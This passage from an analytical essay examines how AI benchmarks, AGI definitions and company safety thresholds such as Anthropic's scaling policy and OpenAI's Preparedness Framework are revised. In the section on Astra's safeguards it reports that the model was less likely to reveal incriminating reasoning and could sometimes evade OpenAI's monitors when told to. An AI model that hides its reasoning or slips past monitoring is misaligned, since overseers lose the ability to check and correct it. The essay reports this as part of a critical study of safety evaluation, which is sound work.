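The model did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. Retaining earlier conclusions evidently helped more than reasoning more each turn. The adapter runs also cost less at every level.

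The foundation keeps the Standard harness because it treats every provider alike, and because the foundation believes a future general intelligence should manage under those conditions. OpenAI argues that customers never use its models with their memory removed. The second column is more useful to buyers who want to know what Astra can do, but comparing Astra with earlier models requires the first, because the announcement gives adapter scores only for Astra.

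Many people compared scores from different columns. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the figures that spread were Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, and that TNW's own launch coverage had used them without mentioning the harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase. Sol's 38.3% came from a harness much like the adapter, but on the public games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the other set, but the foundation's later testing policy describes them as harder, so the relative difficulty of the two sets is unclear.

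The spending limit was also applied inconsistently. The ARC Prize testing policy limits each run to $10,000, and in June, after Opus 4.8 exceeded it, the foundation promised a hard limit per game. All twelve Astra runs exceeded the $10,000 limit, costing between about $17,300 and $49,800 each. A spending limit is part of the harness because it can stop a model before it finishes, so models tested with and without it were not tested under quite the same conditions.

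The benchmark was close to saturated a little over five months after its launch. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Level scores are capped, so most of that advantage doesn't show in its score.

### OpenAI's launch figures

OpenAI also changed its announcement of Astra after publishing it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reconstructed the changes from archived copies of the page. OpenAI first published the page shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, withdrew it for reasons it said it could not disclose, and then republished it with different numbers.

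| Figure | First copy | About 5:20 p.m. | Next evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

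Astra's own FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6%. Two Anthropic scores on a health benchmark rose by one to two points. OpenAI said that most evaluation scores vary by a few points depending on the exact model, software and run, and that it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate for the models people could use. It was considering restoring Sol's lower ExploitBench score because the higher one came from a reasoning level it did not sell.

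On the evening of the launch, the changes made Astra look better. Its predecessor's hallucination rate went from 2.9 to 4.7 times Astra's, and Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics doubled to almost 20 points. By the next evening OpenAI had reversed much of this, and the remaining changes were mixed. The reversal makes deliberate manipulation harder to infer, but readers who saw the page only on launch day did not see the less favorable corrections.

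The foundation's table probably explains one change to Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave the score as 98.6%, the adapter result at maximum effort, while the published figure matches the result at high effort. OpenAI stated on the page that it reports the best score at any effort level. Taking the best of six runs is itself a scoring rule, and it favours a model that testers run more often.

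### Two contrasting revisions

SWE-bench measures how well models fix real bugs in open-source software, using hidden tests to check each fix. In August 2024, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software developers had screened for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original tasks. Because OpenAI reported both scores, readers could tell that the increase came from the change in tasks rather than a better model.

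In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on the screened version too. Its explanation, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, had material faults. Some tests required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features it didn't request. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a capable programmer who saw only the descriptions could not count on scoring much above 84%.

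OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original repairs from memory, since these had been public for years. A model that remembers the required function name can pass an unfair test that a better programmer would fail. Near the top of the scale, a rising score may therefore reflect exposure to the answers more than skill. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then held the best score that OpenAI cited, 80.9%, so OpenAI lost little by leaving the benchmark, but the faults affected every developer's models.

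METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. By 2025 the strongest models were succeeding at most of METR's tasks, leaving few long ones to test them on. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, switched to different software for running the evaluations, and recomputed the estimates for earlier models.

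METR's new tasks substantially changed its time horizon estimates for some models. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to about three and a half hours, while the estimate for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The ratio between the two therefore grew 3.6-fold, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 shortened from about 165 days to 131, which raised the implied annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. If METR had used the new tasks only for new models, some of the difference between the old and new estimates would have looked like a sudden acceleration in AI progress.

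### Correcting faults and losing the thread

The people who revise benchmarks argue that keeping a known fault would be worse than revising the test, because a test that rewards luck or rejects correct repairs misleads everyone who relies on it. ARC Prize adds that private tasks gradually leak as more models take them, so it plans a new version roughly every year. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that last-minute changes to launch figures are normal because the model, its settings and the grading are often still changing.

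Critics answer that readers can no longer tell what has improved. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini also interviewed, said that companies can rerun tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They found that OpenAI's technical documentation for Astra did not give the number of items in its hallucination test. In a forum post, momom2 accuses the makers of ARC-AGI-3 of choosing a metric that guarantees high scores for people and low ones for AI.

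This last complaint has some merit. The slogan that humans score 100% means that at least two people solved each game, and 12 of the 14 people who tried one public game failed to solve it. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. However, the foundation published its formula and the human data for those games, so outsiders can make such criticisms.

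The cases differ most in how easily a reader can separate a change in the test from a change in the models:

| Revision | Announced? | Timing | Older systems rescored? | Whom it favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 scoring rule, April 2026 | Yes, with reasons | Before any high AI score | Overall effect published | People and AI alike |
| ARC-AGI-3 prompt, June 2026 | Yes, in a series of posts | With a new record | No, because of cost | Later GPT and Gemini models |
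| ARC-AGI-3 second harness, September 2026 | Yes, with both scores | With Astra's result | Not in the announcement | Astra at first |
| OpenAI's launch figures, September 2026 | No | After publication | Some figures changed and changed back | Mostly Astra, on launch day |
| SWE-bench Verified dropped, February 2026 | Yes, with an audit | After top scores had levelled off | No, a different benchmark replaced it | No developer clearly |
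| METR's task set, January 2026 | Yes | After the old estimates | Yes | Newer models |

Chen wants companies to report what changed whenever they revise a figure. That would have helped with OpenAI's launch page, but it would not change which faults people look for. OpenAI investigated the ARC-AGI-3 harness because Sol's score was surprisingly low, and audited the SWE-bench tasks that its model kept failing. People who look for faults only after low scores or failures find tests that reject good answers but miss tests that accept bad ones.

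Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 tasks, but ten faulty tests reject its correct answers and ten others accept its wrong ones. The errors cancel, so its measured score is still 70%. If the maintainers examine only the failures and repair the ten tests that were too strict, the score rises to 80%, which is less accurate even though every repair was justified.

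## Changing definitions of AGI and changing safety thresholds, 1950 to 2026

Benchmarks stand in for larger goals, which people also revise. These goals include machine intelligence itself and the levels of ability that would end a contract or require a company to add safeguards or stop training. Rewording the definition of such a level can affect who may sell a model, or whether it goes on sale at all.

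### The AI effect

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes.

Many people regarded chess as another sign of intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov, and critics objected that it had won by brute-force calculation without understanding the game. Speech recognition and the reading of printed text also came to look like ordinary engineering once they worked reliably. The historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that AI's successes pass into other fields and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems. A well-known version of this "AI effect", usually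 credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Taken literally, that definition gives the target a sensitivity of 1, since every advance by machines moves the target just as far.

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran Turing's game with GPT-4.5, which they told to play a humanlike character. After five minutes, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time, so they were right only 27%. Turing's prediction came true about 25 years late, and people still disagreed about whether machines can think.

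Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* offers a good defence of this habit. It argues that solving a problem reveals how that problem differed from general intelligence, and that nobody could have seen the difference beforehand. One of its examples is the AP Biology exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. Five years before GPT-4 did well on it, almost anyone would have said that the exam required substantial reasoning. Shallow reasoning now seems to be enough for a system with an enormous store of knowledge.

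On this view, people only ever used the task as evidence of general intelligence. Suppose they think a new machine has a 10% chance of being generally intelligent. They expect a generally intelligent machine to pass some test 90% of the time, and any other machine to pass 5% of the time. A pass then raises the chance to 67%. If they later learn that narrow machines can also pass 90% of the time, by a method nobody had thought of, the same pass leaves the chance at 10%. Passing the test is then no longer evidence of general intelligence, even though their idea of intelligence hasn't changed.

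The defence works well for Deep Blue, which could only play chess, but less well for a system that passes many unrelated tests. A language model that relies on shallow reasoning and stored knowledge should fail at problems whose solutions nobody has written down. If it solves some of them, its critics need another explanation. Critics who can always find one afterwards are applying a standard that no machine could meet.

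### AGI as a contract term

The goal behind these tests is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter of April 2018 defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That wording has stayed the same since at least March 2019, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

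The definition began to matter commercially in July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. For years afterwards, under the companies' agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it.

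The charter's definition is too loose to settle such a dispute. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement defined AGI differently. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The figure came from documents OpenAI had given to investors.

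Profit is easier to measure than whether a system outperforms people at most work, but it doesn't measure that ability. A system could outperform people at nearly everything and earn little because rivals sold equally good systems cheaply, while a much weaker one could earn $100 billion by showing advertisements to a billion users. The reported definition also depends on what the systems are able to earn, so someone would still have had to forecast their profits.

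In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft kept its exclusive rights until AGI, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed.

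Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed the trigger. The terms of 27 April 2026 give Microsoft a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported its removal. The terms now depend on dates and a cap, so neither company needs to determine whether AGI has arrived.

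In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had been achieved. A year earlier, a formal declaration by OpenAI could have deprived Microsoft of valuable rights, which would have given Microsoft a strong reason to contest it. Under the April terms, the licence and the payments run to the same dates whether or not OpenAI declares AGI. OpenAI's definition still stood in its charter, and none of this shows that the company lowered it. But a declaration without consequences is weaker evidence than one that an opposing party has had a chance to challenge.

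### A goal that looks vaguer from nearby

People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived often accuse each other of moving the goalposts. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has suggested instead that a goal looks clear from a distance and vague up close, even if nobody has moved it.

Suppose three people place AGI at 95, 100 and 110 on some scale of ability. When machines are at 10, all three agree that AGI is far away, and their differences hardly matter. When machines reach 98, none of the three has changed their definition, but the first thinks AGI has arrived, the second thinks it is very close, and the third thinks it is still a considerable way off.

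The charter's wording allows this because "most economically valuable work" could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages. If desk work made up 40% of hours and 60% of wages, an AI that outperformed people at all desk work but no physical work would be AGI measured by wages but not by hours. Nobody had to choose between the two measures in 2018, when no system was close on either.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, list an "illusion of consensus" among six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. If they are right, the earlier clarity was partly an illusion, because people used one word for different goals and had no reason to notice. They conclude that the term is too contested to help researchers choose good goals.

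A confused idea produces disagreement at any distance from the goal, so Irving's argument can't be reversed to treat disagreement as a sign that AGI is near. The forum post *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* makes that inference in its title. One commenter replied that the same reasoning would imply the second coming is near, since people also disagree heavily about what it will look like. Irving's explanation does make a testable prediction: each person's earlier definition should match their present one if people have only got closer to the goal, but not if they have changed the goal.

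### Anthropic's scaling policy

AI companies have also promised to take precautions when their models reach certain levels of ability. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, the policy required Anthropic to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The policy specified ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until Anthropic knew more about models that capable.

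PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if Anthropic's progress exceeded its ability to comply. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

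Anthropic has revised the policy often. The table lists some of the smaller changes that Anthropic (2026) records in its public log.

| Version | Change | Effect on what Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Time between evaluations rises from three months to six | Looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes with moderate resources | Stricter |
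| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to cover sophisticated insiders in general | Looser |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Threshold for speeding up AI research means doubling overall progress, not researchers' productivity | Looser than one reading of the old text |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside review of risk reports | Stricter |

Anthropic lengthened its evaluation interval after finishing a round of evaluations three days late. It said that the delay had allowed better testing and that a longer interval would prevent rushed work. That argument is reasonable, but the new rule added about ninety days when three would have covered the lapse.

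The insider change was small, and Anthropic described it as minor. Previously, the security standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The timing was awkward because Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it first activated ASL-3 safeguards and had to start meeting it.

Progress in AI depends on computing power as well as on researchers, so an AI system could double what researchers get done without doubling overall progress. Models would probably reach a threshold for researchers' productivity sooner than one for overall progress. Anthropic said that it had always meant overall progress and that the edit in version 3.1 did not significantly change the policy.

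### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a much larger change. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update yet. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic sets nonbinding goals for its own safety work in a public roadmap and commits to grading its progress on them openly. It must also publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

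The wording of the general aim also changed. Version 2.2 aimed to keep risks below acceptable levels, while the introduction to version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to making sure that the benefits of the company's models exceed their costs for the world at large. These standards can conflict, because a model with an unacceptable chance of causing a catastrophe could still pass a comparison of costs and benefits if its expected benefits were large enough.

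Anthropic's models were close to at least one threshold at the time. On 10 February, two weeks before the new version, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerns the automation of AI research. It added that ruling out a crossing with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had found and reduced the main risks from models with goals of their own.

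Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement of the new version. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Second, Anthropic said that the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, it thought that one company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that judged security against the most capable state hackers to be "currently not possible".

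Anthropic says that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that it chose not to because doing so would have undermined the policy's intent.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw its rewrite of the policy as a broken promise, and that some now consider such commitments worthless at any lab. The employee who led the rewrite replied in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee also conceded that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

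A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* thought this missed the point. The commenter argued that if the promise had always depended on other companies, the policy could have said so directly, and that Anthropic employees had not described it that way in conversation. The summary at the front of version 2.2 supports the commenter, since it states the commitment without any condition about rivals. Both sides can be right about the text, because a company can reserve the right to change a promise and still lead people to rely on it.

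### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. According to Fortune (2025), the company had said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped the low and medium levels and kept two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development.

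The change is smaller than it sounds. The first framework's limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a highly capable model if its safeguards had lowered the rating enough. Under the second version, OpenAI rates the capability itself and then judges whether the safeguards are good enough, but no longer assigns a named level to the remaining risk.

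The second version also removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and decided that persuasion did not fit its criteria. It also moved nuclear risks to a list for further research. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that the framework now covers only specific dangers that OpenAI can name and measure in advance.

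Another addition allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce it. It must also remain more protective than the rival, which limits how far standards could fall. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 80 and a rival's rated 50, OpenAI could go down to just above 50. A rival with the same rule could not use OpenAI's move to justify going lower, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be stronger. The standard would stop falling near the level of the least careful company with such a model, which could be very low.

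In April 2025 OpenAI believed that its models could not yet cause severe harm even without safeguards, although it described itself as "on the cusp" of systems that could. Two months later its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. The Critical threshold was further off, and OpenAI had not written the safeguards for it. The framework called for halting further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the new version, noted that the company hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

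OpenAI had not yet updated its safety framework when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in its unreleased model Astra. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company would "evolve" the framework. It also described a two-week pause in some training, a hold on the company's largest planned run, and new monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watched. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. The title refers to the July break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part.

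OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack on the computer running the browser. *Path to Astra* also judged the safeguards sufficient for release, and OpenAI released the model on 3 September.

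OpenAI kept the threshold almost exactly as it had published it in April 2025 and announced that its own model had crossed it, which delayed a valuable product. But it wrote much of the standard for safeguards in August, when it already had a finished or nearly finished model. It paused some work and continued other work under stricter controls. Whether that satisfied the instruction to halt depends on when the new standard counts as specified, which OpenAI itself decided.

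The evidence for the safeguards was mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters might have stopped the requests that Astra didn't refuse. In a simulation with bait targets, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra never did. Another safeguard was monitoring the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to.

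OpenAI had not published a minimum refusal rate beforehand, so outsiders could see that 91.5% was an improvement but not whether it was enough. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, shows that OpenAI was still developing a framework for the evidence it should require before continuing such training.

### How goals erode

Researchers who study organisations have a simple model of how standards fall, called eroding goals or drift to low performance. An organisation that falls short of its standard can improve its performance, which takes time and money, or lower the standard, which is quick. If it does some of each, its performance and its standard meet somewhere between where they started.

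Let S be the standard and P the performance. At each step, the standard closes a fraction s of the gap and performance closes a fraction p:

S(t+1) = S(t) − s(S(t) − P(t))

P(t+1) = P(t) + p(S(t) − P(t))

The quantity pS + sP stays constant, because whatever the first term loses the second gains. The two therefore meet at

(pS₀ + sP₀)/(p + s)

where S₀ and P₀ are the starting values. The table starts with a standard of 100 and a performance of 40.

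| Standard closes per step | Performance closes per step | Gap after 5 steps | Performance after 5 steps | Meeting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 35.4 | 64.6 | 100 |
| 10% | 10% | 19.7 | 60.2 | 70 |
| 30% | 10% | 4.7 | 53.8 | 55 |

The organisation in the bottom row has almost closed its gap, and it is performing worst.

Any level at which the standard and performance are equal is a fixed point, so nothing in the model brings the standard back up to 100, and setbacks do lasting damage. Suppose the organisation in the middle row has settled at 70 and an accident reduces its performance to 50. The standard and performance then meet at 60, and a second accident of the same size would leave them at 50. The standard also rises when performance exceeds it, much as people's idea of a sufficient income rises with what they earn.

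### Erosion or new knowledge

For a safety framework, P is the quality of the safeguards in place and S is the quality the company requires. More capable models need better safeguards, so the gap between P and S can grow even while a company's safeguards are improving.

Revisions near a threshold are what one would expect from either erosion or learning. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month the standard came into force, and rewrote the policy when it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached a threshold. That timing looks suspicious, but people also learn most about a threshold when they get close to it, as Anthropic did when its quick biology tests stopped being informative. Since version 2.1 of the policy, Anthropic has also committed to reconsidering its capability thresholds whenever it moves up to stricter safeguards.

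The direction of the changes is a better guide. Erosion should mostly loosen requirements that a company is failing to meet, whereas new knowledge should sometimes tighten them. The smaller changes to Anthropic's policy included both loosening and tightening. Anthropic also raised a standard as its performance improved. It had met a roadmap goal to launch certain ambitious security projects, and in April 2026 it replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the same projects.

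Anthropic justified version 3.0 partly by what it had learned about the ambiguity of its thresholds, but that ambiguity does not explain why it had to drop the promise to pause. By its own account, it had applied the stricter safeguards in unclear cases, and it could have continued to do so. The ambiguity mainly weakened its case for persuading others to act. Its argument about what one company can manage alone does explain the change, and is close to the mechanism of eroding goals. Anthropic said it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable", which sets the standard at a level the company can meet.

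Still, the model leaves out two things about this case. First, the old standard disappears in the model, whereas Anthropic kept its more demanding safeguards in writing as recommendations for the industry, and its risk reports must discuss the gaps between those recommendations and its own practice. Second, the 2023 policy rested on a hope that governments would be coordinating safeguards by the time AI models became this capable. If a company pauses alone while its rivals continue, the world may be no safer, so learning that they will continue is a legitimate reason to reconsider. But any company could give this reason at any time, and its strength depends on predictions about rivals that outsiders can seldom check.

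OpenAI's case fits the model less well. OpenAI narrowed its framework by removing persuasion, but the reason it gave was the kind of harm the framework was meant to cover, not the difficulty of meeting a requirement. It kept its capability threshold for cybersecurity under pressure. It had never set a level for the required safeguards, so they could not erode from one. Anthropic had left ASL-4 undefined for much the same reason, which was that nobody could yet say what such models would need. Waiting avoids committing to the wrong safeguards years ahead, but the people who eventually set the standard already know what their company has built and how much a delay would cost.

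## Criteria fixed in advance: what they prevent and where they fail

A company that writes its safety standard after building a model can write one that the model already meets. The obvious remedy is to fix the standard beforehand. Scientists, competition organisers and benchmark designers have tried this for years, with mixed results, partly because "fixed" can mean several things.

### Four meanings of "fixed"

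Stating each criterion before its result prevents anyone from changing it to suit that result, but later criteria can still shift to match the learners' performance. A teacher who announces a pass mark of 60 on Monday can't lower it on Friday to suit the marks. But if the class averages 55, the teacher can announce a pass mark of 55 before the next exam.

A criterion may also be independent of the learner, like the uninfluenceable reward functions of Armstrong and colleagues. The target sensitivity is then 0, and only external drift can move the target. A rule stated beforehand can still depend on the learner. Majority-vote training used the same rule throughout, but its labels changed as the model changed.

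A constant criterion prevents all three failures in the scalar model if the step size is between 0 and 1. In practice, when people chose the criterion also matters a lot. If the teacher sets the pass mark after seeing the first class's results and then keeps it for twenty years, the criterion is constant, but the first class was certain to do well by it.

People can agree to change a criterion only under a published rule, such as one that requires a dated version with reasons for each change. The target can still move, but readers can see when it did.

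| The criterion is | Learner never arrives | Learner arrives somewhere else | Target comes to the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated before the result | Possible | Possible | Prevented for that result, if the statement names the target itself |
| Independent of the learner | Only through external drift | Only through external drift | Only by coincidence |
| Constant over time | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented, if people chose it before the result |
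| Changed only by a published rule | Possible, but visible | Possible, but visible | Possible, but visible |

A criterion can meet all four descriptions and still measure the wrong thing.

### Outcome switching in clinical trials

A clinical trial may measure many outcomes, such as deaths, pain and days in hospital. Researchers are supposed to name the primary outcomes, which matter most in judging the treatment, before the trial starts. If they choose afterwards, luck can make a useless treatment look effective. Suppose a trial measures 14 unrelated outcomes, and each has a 5% chance of a significant result when the treatment does nothing. The chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. Real outcomes tend to be related, which lowers this figure.

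Public registers record a trial's chosen outcomes with a date. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether published papers kept to those outcomes. For each of the 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, they compared the paper with the protocol or register entry from before the trial. All five journals endorsed a guideline that requires authors to report every planned outcome and declare any change.

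The papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of about five per trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 broke the guideline.

Goldacre and colleagues counted a declared change of outcome as correct reporting, because researchers often have good reasons to make one. Their figures therefore measure undeclared changes. They added two outcomes to their own study late and declared both. They did not assess whether each change made a treatment look better, but they cite a 2015 review in which eight studies had examined this, and switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

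The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Checking a single trial took between one and seven hours, so few readers would do it themselves. Stating outcomes in advance gives limited protection if nobody compares them with the outcomes published, or if journals won't print the comparison.

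### Positive results in registered reports

Psychologists use two forms of advance commitment. In ordinary preregistration, researchers post their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the paper at that stage, so a disappointing result can't prevent publication.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that contained the phrase "test the hypothesis". They recorded whether the results supported the first hypothesis in each paper. The results supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers, according to van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) in *Preregistration in practice*.

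The main objection to these comparisons is that researchers may use registered reports to test different kinds of hypotheses than they test in standard papers. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, notes that guaranteed publication makes the format attractive for testing ideas that researchers doubt. The format may also attract more careful researchers. None of the comparisons used random assignment, so they can't establish how much of the difference the format caused.

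But selection probably can't explain the whole gap. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers were true, studies with 80% statistical power would support only 80% of them, and many psychology studies have samples too small to reach that power. Selective publication, flexible analysis or generous readings of the results therefore probably contributed to the 96%.

O'Mahony made a closer comparison by matching each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, and by coding all the hypotheses instead of only the first. On average, registered reports at least partly supported 46% of their hypotheses, compared with 78% in ordinary papers. The matching removes differences between journals but not between the hypotheses that researchers chose to test. The coders also knew which kind of paper they were reading.

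Ordinary preregistration seems to have a weaker effect. Van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered, and found almost the same share of positive results, 69% and 68%. The preregistered studies had larger samples (a median of 216 participants versus 116), but adjusting for sample size made no difference.

One explanation is that preregistration still lets journals reject negative results and authors withhold them. If so, much of the benefit of registered reports comes from deciding to publish before the results are known. The evidence for this is indirect, because the studies selected and counted hypotheses differently. AI developers who name a benchmark beforehand can likewise publish only the runs that went well.

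### Held-out tests and the ImageNet replication

Machine-learning researchers traditionally keep a test set separate from the training data. The questions and answers stay constant, but developers see their scores, adjust their models and try again. After enough attempts, a model may fit accidental features of the test.

ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark behind much of the progress of the 2010s, seemed likely to have this problem after years of reuse. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions.

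Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

With a test of this size, chance could explain only about one point of the drop. If developers had fitted their models to the old test, the later models, which followed more rounds of adjustment, should have lost the most. But each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images they had collected, accuracy returned almost to its original level.

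Reusing the test therefore did less damage than many people expected. But a careful attempt to reproduce the same criterion still moved it by more than ten points, which Recht and colleagues equated with roughly five years of progress.

### A leaderboard that reveals less

Competitions are more exposed to this problem because participants can submit many entries and see a public score for each. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no understanding of the task. On a test of yes-or-no questions, the attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps the sets that score at least 50%, and answers each question with the majority vote among them. These sets agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and voting combines their small advantages. By a rough calculation, 1,000 random entries on a test with 4,000 hidden answers would produce a final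 entry that scores about 61% on that test but 50% on new questions.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what participants learn from each entry. The organiser first chooses a minimum improvement, η, and then does the following for each team:

1. The team's recorded error starts at infinity, so its first entry always counts as an improvement.
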